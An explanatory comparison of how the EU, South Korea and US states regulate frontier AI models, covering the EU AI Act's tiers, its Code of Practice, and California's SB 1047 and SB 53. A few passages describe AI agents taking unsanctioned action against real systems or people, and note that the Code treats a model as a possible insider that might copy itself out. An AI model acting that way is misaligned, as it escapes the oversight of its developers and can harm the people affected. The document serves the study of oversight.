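# How frontier AI rules are designed: the EU, the United States, China and other jurisdictions compared

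## What is being regulated and the terms the laws use

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, official guidance and company commitments that apply to the most capable AI models, the ones behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) that developers in the United States and China build most of these models, while the risks reach every country. Governments began to give the subject serious attention in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. European legislators were then hurrying to extend a draft AI law to generative models, and OpenAI itself favoured licences for powerful ones, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

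The laws use two terms for the models they regulate. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers the "general-purpose AI model". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, defines this as a model of significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many kinds of product. US state laws cover the "frontier model", which they define by a very large amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, so the developer of a modest general-purpose model can have duties in Europe but none in California.

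### Models, systems and the firms behind them

A model is a trained component, in essence a large file of numbers that turns an input into an output. People use it through an AI system. *Recital 97* of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describes models as essential components of AI systems and explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

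The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use.

Suppose a laboratory trains a large model and sells access to it. A software company licenses the model, adds a chat window and standing instructions, and sells the result under its own brand as a customer-service chatbot. An airline buys the chatbot for its website. In EU terms, the laboratory is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the system, and the airline is the deployer.

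Each of them has different duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, the laboratory must keep technical documentation, tell the software company what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model is among the most advanced, the laboratory must also evaluate it, limit its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The software company instead has transparency duties under Article 50 of the Act. It must design the chatbot so that customers know they are dealing with a machine, and put machine-readable marks on the content the chatbot generates. The airline is a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, deployers have duties when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, publish deepfakes,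 or publish AI-written text on matters of public interest without human review. Using a chatbot to answer questions about lost luggage triggers none of these duties.

California's frontier law, SB 53, by contrast, places duties on only one of the three firms in this chain, the laboratory. It binds an entity that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act also applies only to model developers, CSIS notes. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered auditors and firms that supply computing power.

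A firm's role depends on what it does, so it can change. A laboratory that sells its own chatbot is the provider of both the model and the chatbot, and both sets of duties apply. Under the interpretation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an airline that builds a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name becomes a provider. A software company that retrains a licensed model becomes a model provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and even then it has to document only its changes.

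A licence can also determine who counts as the model's provider. If the software company is outside the EU and later brings its chatbot to the European market, the laboratory generally remains the provider. But if the laboratory has clearly excluded European use, the software company becomes the provider, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27* by the law firm Freshfields. The model duties then fall on a firm that may know little about how the laboratory trained the model.

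The division between model and system also determines which authority supervises which company. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. It also supervises a system if the same company provides both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In the example, the customer sees only one chatbot, but the AI Office supervises the laboratory and a national authority supervises the software company.

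The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it a system, so the European Commission applies the rules for both general-purpose models and systems to it.

### Whether to regulate the model or its use

Older AI policy mostly dealt with applications, such as hiring tools, medical devices and facial recognition cameras. The case for also regulating the underlying models is that dangerous abilities originate there. Schwab and colleagues argue that training establishes a model's capabilities, including any capacity to help with biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that every system built on the model inherits them. Since one model serves many purposes, no single application reveals all its capabilities. For example, an airline's records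 of a chatbot that rebooks flights would not show whether the underlying model could help someone culture a pathogen, and the airline has neither the access nor the expertise to find out.

Their example is sexual imagery of children. The developer determines whether a model can produce it by choosing the training data and tuning the model for safety, but the images may appear anywhere the model is used. The European Commission also makes a practical argument for its own rules, which is that many products rely on the same few models, and the firms that build those products cannot meet their legal duties without information that only the model's developer has.

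The opposing view is that the law should bind the party that chooses what a model is used for, because harm arises in use. An applicant can use a model to improve a job application, and an employer can use the same model to reject it. Whether the rejection was unfair depends on the employer's criteria, the pool of applicants and what the staff did with the score, none of which the developer knows. On this view, duties on the developer mostly add cost without affecting the decision that causes the harm. Much of the AI Act follows this reasoning. The high-risk category in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview is a list of uses, including CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery.

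Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues treat as the leading sceptic, reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds. He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its Act, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that the US federal government sees control over domestic AI development as a strategic matter in which foreigners have no say. He concludes that countries without a frontier developer should govern how people deploy models. This argument is about leverage, so it could be right even if the danger originates in training. It is much weaker for California, where several developers have their headquarters.

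Which of the two positions is stronger for a given harm depends on whether the party closest to the use could notice the danger and prevent it. An employer can check a hiring tool for bias. But when someone uses a chatbot to help make a weapon, the user is the wrongdoer and the chatbot company may see nothing unusual, so only the developer can act in advance. Schwab and colleagues hold that duties at one end of the chain cannot simply replace duties at the other, and legislators have mostly acted as if they agreed. The AI Act has rules for both layers. In the United States, the law firm ZwillGen reports that some states have addressed frontier models, while others have targeted particular uses such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

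A model's capabilities depend only partly on its training. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) lists expected tool use and context length (how much text a model can take in at once) among the facts that may bear on what a model can do. A company that builds a system may connect the model to tools that the laboratory never tried. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Those cases support testing before release, but they involved models that had been given the means to act, not models on their own.

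### Duties before release and liability after harm

Where a law attaches its duties also affects when it can work. Schwab and colleagues divide prohibitions by their target, and each target calls for a different kind of check:

- A ban on a capability, such as the ability to give detailed help with a nerve agent, means little unless someone tests the model before release.
- A ban on a use, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, requires an authority to watch what firms do.
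- A ban on an outcome, such as a death, comes into play once the outcome has occurred, through incident reports and lawsuits.

In a study of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, prohibitions address uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

Duties before release, such as testing, documentation and notifying an authority, apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. The software company in the example could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if its chatbot fails to identify itself as AI, even if no customer is harmed. Liability applies after someone suffers a loss. A court decides who was responsible, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to take care beforehand.

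Under liability, the regulator doesn't have to guess in advance which precautions matter. But liability works poorly if the damage exceeds what the developer could pay, or if victims cannot trace the harm to a particular model. Duties before release avoid both problems but also burden developers of harmless models. A legal system can combine these duties with liability.

### How strict, how specific and how binding

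Risk-based regulation means that the rules become stricter as the expected harm rises. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, and it sorts AI systems into four levels. At the top are nine banned practices. High-risk uses come next, then systems that owe transparency, such as the airline's chatbot, and last the large remainder with minimal risk or none. The level depends on the use. If the software company sold a version of its chatbot to rank job applicants, that version would count as high-risk, although the model inside had not changed. (The high-risk rules do not apply yet: amendments in 2026 postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.)

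The Act has a separate, shorter scale for models. Providers of all general-purpose models have basic duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more. That term covers large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models, including harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The US state laws use a narrower term, "catastrophic risk", which refers to mass casualties or very large economic losses. In California, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

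A principle-based rule states the aim and leaves the regulated firm or the regulator to work out the means. A rule's strictness is separate from its level of detail, so a regime can be both risk-based and principle-based. The chatbot rule in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, for example, is risk-based because it applies to a class of systems that legislators chose for their risk of deception. It is also largely principle-based, because it requires that people be told clearly, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, but the European Commission confirms that the Act prescribes no particular technique for telling them. Other parts of the Act are more specific. For instance, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, and the Commission expects some of these notices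 before training has finished.

Lawyers also distinguish hard law, meaning binding rules such as statutes and regulations, from soft law, meaning non-binding instruments such as guidance, voluntary codes and public pledges. One such pledge is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 leading AI companies signed. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU departed from common practice by choosing binding rules, since regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. Soft law is still broadly the norm outside the United States and China. Of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected up to 30 July 2026, only 22% are in binding law. That figure gives every provision equal weight and excludes defence and national security.

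Soft law can have practical force. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them should expect to have to defend that choice. Voluntary codes work similarly. A company may decline to sign the EU's code on marking AI-generated content, but it must then prove compliance by other means, and the Commission warns that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information.

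### Timeline

- 2023: the United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and President Biden issues Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.
- May 2024: AI companies sign the Seoul commitments, by the chronology in CSIS.
- June 2024: the EU adopts the AI Act, which enters into force on 1 August.
- 2 August 2025: the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
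- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, the first US state law to regulate frontier developers directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- 2 August 2026: the AI Office gains the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

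## The EU and South Korea: one general law with extra duties for the most capable models

The European Union and South Korea each regulate AI through a single law that covers all sectors and adds duties for the most capable models. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, making the country the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*).

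### The case for one law

A government could instead leave AI to the laws it already has on employment, consumer credit, medical devices and other fields. The first argument against this is that those laws leave gaps. The European Commission gives the example of someone who is turned down for a job or public benefits. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a particular result, so the applicant may be unable to show that the system was unfair, even where discrimination is already banned. A general law can require every vendor to keep the records applicants would need as evidence, including vendors in fields that have no regulator.

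A general law also protects people equally. Under separate sectoral laws, the same scoring tool could face strict checks when a bank uses it and none when a landlord does. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, describes the Act's rules as "horizontal" and states that their purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights consistently.

The commercial argument for a common law is that, without one, a company that sells a hiring tool across the EU might have to satisfy up to 27 national laws. Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the functioning of the internal market first among the Act's purposes.

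The main drawback of one general law is that it overlaps with existing product rules. A factory robot already has to meet the EU's machinery rules, and the AI Act added requirements for the AI inside it. In 2026 legislators responded by taking machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must now write corresponding AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, it must specify by August 2027 which of the AI Act's duties can lapse because product law already protects people at least as well. The case for one law is therefore stronger for software such as hiring tools and credit scoring, which product-safety law does not cover, than for sectors with mature safety regimes.

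### How the AI Act sorts uses

Chapter II of the Act bans nine practices. Nobody may use AI to manipulate people harmfully, to exploit their vulnerabilities, to give them social scores or to predict that a particular person will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use it to read emotions. The Act also bans indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage to build facial recognition databases, using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics and, with narrow exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Those eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth covers AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or of children, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

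Chapter III covers high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is safety components of products that EU law already regulates and that need an outside check before sale, such as surgical robots. The second is systems whose use, such as recruitment, is listed in the Act's Annex III. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

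Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training and test data that meet quality criteria, write technical documentation, and run a quality management system. Before the system goes on sale, it must go through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. After that, the provider must monitor its performance and report serious incidents. According to the European Union, the requirements target problems particular to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack.

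Chapter IV contains the transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content. Most began to apply in August 2026, but companies whose content generators were already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks.

### From uses to models

The first draft of the Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after generative AI spread, as Smuha notes, because the original method of classification did not suit these models. The high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, but a lab that sells access to a general-purpose model cannot name one purpose, and its customers will find uses it never considered.

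Chapter V therefore classifies models by what they can do. Schwab and colleagues credit the Act with establishing general-purpose AI as a regulatory concept. The lower tier, in Article 53, covers all providers of such models and consists of the documentation and copyright duties. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk. Under the definition that accompanies Article 55, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

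- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to people or society.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

None of these conditions refers to a particular use. A model usually enters the upper tier because its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, though the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

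Article 55 sets out the upper tier's extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must also deal with systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

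A laboratory therefore cannot reduce its Article 55 duties by telling customers what not to do with the model. But if the provider of an ordinary system clearly specifies that it must not be turned into a high-risk system, the provider does not have to help a customer who converts it anyway.

The use-based and model-based rules also overlap in one case, when a company builds a model into a high-risk system. The company and the model's supplier must then agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

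A drawback of classifying models by capability is that someone has to test a model to learn what it can do, whereas a regulator can usually learn a product's use from its marketing. Article 55 gives little guidance on how to do this testing, which is covered in a separate document.

### What the Code's safety chapter requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a provider can meet its Article 55 duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signing is voluntary. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed but Meta has not, so Meta must show compliance another way.

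Suppose that the laboratory whose model ended up in the airline's chatbot has signed the Code and is about to train a successor.

The laboratory first writes a safety framework and shares it with the AI Office. In the Code, the European Commission states that the framework's purpose is to outline the processes that keep systemic risks acceptable. METR (2025) interprets this to mean that the framework describes how the laboratory will carry out five later commitments, three on assessing risks and two on reducing them. The framework must also name who in the laboratory is responsible for each task. The laboratory must then implement the framework and keep it up to date.

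**Risk identification.** Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

It must also look for other systemic risks that its particular model might create. For example, the Act's duties extend to threats to fundamental rights (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

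**Analysis and evaluation.** For each risk, the laboratory estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, partly by testing the model. The Code says evaluators should have enough computing power and staff, and it recommends giving them at least twenty business days with the model before release. As far as security permits, they should be able to inspect the model's internal activations and written reasoning, and to use a version with few guardrails if one exists. Without such a version, a test might show only that the model refuses to help, and not what it could do if someone got around the refusal. In many cases, the Code also expects outside evaluators to take part.

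**Acceptance criteria.** The laboratory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept by defining risk tiers, mostly in terms of capabilities it can measure. A model might reach one tier, for example, if it gives an untrained person substantial help in producing a known pathogen. The criteria must include a safety margin because tests can miss capabilities. If the risk is not acceptable, the laboratory must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withhold the release.

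This is the most important step and the most open to criticism, because the Code lets each company decide where to draw the line, and companies under commercial pressure have a motive to be lenient. However, each company must justify its choice to the AI Office, which can compare it with competitors' choices. An official number would leave less room for leniency, but nobody yet has a good basis for setting one, and a number from mid-2025 would probably be out of date by now.

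**Safety mitigations.** The laboratory then adds safeguards to reduce each risk to the accepted level. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or release it to a small group first. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

**The security goal.** A safeguard on the laboratory's own service does not help if someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere, so the laboratory must state which attackers it will keep out. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code counts the model itself as a possible insider, in case it tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. The minimum does not cover foreign intelligence services. That is a notable gap for models of strategic value, although defending against a determined state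 is far more expensive and a company may set a higher goal.

Before the model goes on the EU market, the laboratory sends the AI Office a model report. The report describes the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation, records the risk assessment and safeguards, and explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. It must also describe any role outside evaluators played. The laboratory publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

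The laboratory can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to respond to the report or give permission. The AI Office can act afterwards if it finds the report inadequate.

The duties continue after release. The company must report serious incidents, give its risk staff adequate money, computing power and information, and remind its workers every year of its whistleblower policy. The chapter requires the company to assess itself in a set order and give reasons that an expert regulator can examine. How much this achieves depends on whether the regulator has the staff and the will to examine them.

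### The 2026 amendments

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Digital Omnibus, which enacted it, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for uses on the Annex III list, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

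Each month of delay increases the number of high-risk systems outside the rules, because a system that goes on sale before the new date is exempt from the duties until its provider significantly changes the design. Further units of the same model can still be sold after that date without complying. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

The Commission justified the delay by arguing that companies could not comply in time. The technical standards that would tell them how to meet the requirements were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point, although the deadline had passed in August 2025, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concludes that starting on time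 would have raised costs without justification.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are more cosmetic than real and merely gave Brussels more time. Her description of the changes is largely right for companies that make hiring software, which will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026. It fits machinery makers less well, because they are no longer under the main regime at all. The amendments also simplified paperwork for smaller firms and weakened the duty to train staff in AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level.

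Critics who want strict rules can also object to the delay. People who apply for jobs or loans must wait another sixteen months for the promised protection because European standards bodies and governments missed their own deadlines. The extra time will be useful only if the standards bodies finish their work. The amended law requires the Commission to publish several sets of guidance by 2027, but it cannot guarantee that the standards will be ready.

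In one respect the Omnibus made the Act stricter, by adding the ninth ban. It covers realistic sexual or intimate depictions of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material. "Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, were the immediate cause. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- The system's purpose is to make such material.
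- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

Business users break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

The second situation matters for general image generators, whose makers do not intend them for abuse. Here the provider's liability depends on what the system can do and how well it is protected, so the list of bans shares some of the reasoning behind the model chapter. The legislators did not ban the capability itself. The European Union states that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images, and it lists refusal training, content filters and abuse detection among the suitable safeguards.

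The amendments barely changed the rules for general-purpose models. Articles 53 and 55 stayed the same, and the AI Office's enforcement powers over models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The only amendment within the model chapter removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity by a formal legal act, though the Commission must still publish its view of whether a code is adequate. Outside the chapter, model providers gained limited permission to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias.

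This difference fits the reasons for the delay. The AI Office supervises the model rules centrally, so they do not depend on 27 national authorities, and the Code had been available in place of technical standards since July 2025. As a result, the part of the Act that legislators added last came into full operation before the high-risk rules that had been central from the start.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

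South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. Much of the detail is in an Enforcement Decree, which the president signed on 21 January 2026, one day before the law took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers both and has issued guidelines on how to apply them. The guidelines are not binding, but Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* calls them the best current indication of how the law will work.

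The Act covers companies that develop AI or use it to offer products or services, including foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea. Foreign companies without a Korean address must appoint a local representative if they have annual revenue above 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI revenue above 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in the country. The Act's three sets of duties roughly correspond to the EU's main categories.

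Transparency duties apply to generative AI and to "high-impact AI", the Korean equivalent of high-risk systems. High-impact AI means systems in sensitive fields such as healthcare, recruitment and lending. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), companies that offer these systems must also give a meaningful explanation of the system's results and the main criteria behind them, along with an overview of the training data. They must have a plan to protect users, allow people to intervene, and document their safety measures. But they only have to "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

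The safety duties apply to "high-performance AI", which Cooley describes as systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's figure, so a model can be in the EU's upper tier but not Korea's. According to the blog markkorea, Article 32 of the Korean law requires operators to manage risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. These duties resemble the EU Code in outline but lack its detailed requirements for acceptance criteria, a security goal and a report before each release.

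The EU sets separate duties for a model and for the systems built on it, and these often fall on different companies. Korea instead applies both its compute threshold and its list of sensitive fields to AI systems. A single system can therefore be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
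|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Nine | None |
| Sensitive uses | High-risk systems; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | High-impact AI; duties in force since January 2026 |
| Most capable AI | Models with systemic risk, usually above 10^25 operations | High-performance AI, at least 10^26 operations |
| Detailed instructions for that tier | Voluntary Code of Practice | Non-binding ministry guidelines |
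| Enforcement against that tier | Possible since August 2026 | Mostly suspended until at least January 2027 |

The last row reflects a decision by the Korean ministry to begin gently. During the consultation on the decree, it rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves but promised flexible enforcement, as Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported. The ministry has put off fines for at least a year. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that investigations are generally on hold too, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim includes corrective orders in the pause. (One news site, AlgeriaTech, maintains that only fines are on hold, but the other two sources are closer to the ministry's announcements.)

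Even after the pause, the penalties will be small. The maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000) per violation, according to AlgeriaTech, for failures such as ignoring a corrective order or not appointing a representative. Such a fine is negligible for a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. Companies may still comply if they fear bad publicity or want good relations with the ministry.

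Critics say the government deliberately made the law harmless. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect of the grace period as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government renamed the main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, and interprets this as a sign that growth now has priority over supervision. The ministry speaks of "minimum regulation" and has set up a help desk for companies. According to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, it also planned to start a task force in February 2026 to review the Act and its guidelines.

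Both governments gave companies more time in 2026. The EU postponed its high-risk duties but kept its model rules enforceable, while South Korea put all its duties into force but suspended most of the consequences of breaking them. A Korean job applicant already has a legal right to an explanation of a high-impact system's results, though the authorities are unlikely to penalise a company that refuses to give one. Applicants in the EU will have to wait for that right. Frontier developers face more risk in the EU, where a breach of the safety duties could now be costly.

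## US states: disclosure duties for the largest frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed much narrower laws than the EU or South Korea. These laws apply to a small number of companies and deal only with catastrophic risk, so they don't cover hiring tools, credit scoring or deepfakes. They mainly require large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing that risk and follow it. No state official has to approve the plan or the model before release.

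### The argument for disclosure

A law of this kind imposes no compliance costs on most of the industry. In the findings that open California's SB 53, legislators say they wanted to track the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Even the companies it covers had to create little from scratch, because the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. But legislators complained that some developers' reports were too thin or inconsistent to protect the public.

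Such a law also stays up to date for longer, because it doesn't name the tests a developer must run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes several changes in the nine months after September 2024. Developers began to improve models by using more computing power when people use them, as well as during training. DeepSeek's R1 model showed that a given level of performance now took less compute, and AI agents became much more capable. A statute that required specific tests in 2024, even the right ones for that time, would have missed much of this.

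The most persuasive argument for disclosure rules is that they produce the information legislators would need to write stricter rules or decide against them. Some experts think that AI-enabled weapons attacks or loss of control are decades away, while others think that society-wide harm could come within months. Legislators may act too late if they wait for proof, but if they act early they may require precautions that do not work. Disclosure rules are useful whichever group is right, provided that someone later uses the information.

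### SB 1047 and its veto

California first tried to impose much stronger duties. In August 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Before training a model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control.

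Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance. An independent auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior officer would sign a statement for the attorney general.

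The bill also covered companies that do not develop models. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to identify the customer and its payment method, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the rented machines. Auditors would have faced penalties for deliberately or recklessly breaking the auditing rules. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the bill's definitions.

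Many people in Silicon Valley opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, according to Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave several reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. It could therefore give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
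- It took no account of where a model was used. A large model performing a basic function would have faced the same strict standards as one making critical decisions.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

He agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might have to act alone.

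The first two reasons would lead to quite different laws, one covering more models and the other covering uses. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, does neither. It keeps the same compute threshold, adds a revenue threshold for the main duties, and still applies regardless of where a model is used. But it demands less of the companies it covers, and a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers a duty to publish a document than when it triggers a duty to withhold a product.

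### From the California Report to SB 53

The third reason had a more direct result, a study of how the state should govern AI. Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead it. Their working group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final California Report on 17 June.

The report takes no position on any bill. It sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", and draws partly on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research on their products, and energy companies, which had documented the risks of climate change internally. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI developers of the same motives. They argue that the company closest to a danger often knows most about it, so the public needs access to that knowledge and an independent way to check it.

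They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, much of it from the developers themselves. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. These examples support the case for disclosure, but the evidence depended on companies that could have stopped publishing it at any time.

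Wiener's new bill was already before the legislature when the report appeared. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations with a "light-touch approach". The enacted law, SB 53, includes several of them. The report recommended that developers publish information about their systems, and the law requires safety frameworks and transparency reports. The law also includes whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events, both of which the report recommended. The report advised the state to keep its thresholds under review, and the Department of Technology must now recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions.

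SB 53 adopted less of the "verify" half of the motto. The report called for legal protection for outside researchers who evaluate models, but SB 53 contains none. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

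### How SB 53 makes a company's own rules binding

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law lets the developer decide the content, but the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and its response to safety incidents.

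Suppose the laboratory behind the airline's chatbot writes in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. The Act doesn't require that promise, but once the laboratory has made it, releasing a model without the test breaks the law. The attorney general can then sue for a civil penalty without showing that anyone was harmed or that the model was dangerous.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On that wording, it could drop a commitment to outside testing, release the model the next day, and publish the change and its justification three weeks later.

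Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each model by the time they release it. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. The "system cards" that many developers already publish with their models are enough if they contain this information.

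California's frameworks and transparency reports are public, unlike the model reports that the EU's AI Office receives. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity, but they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

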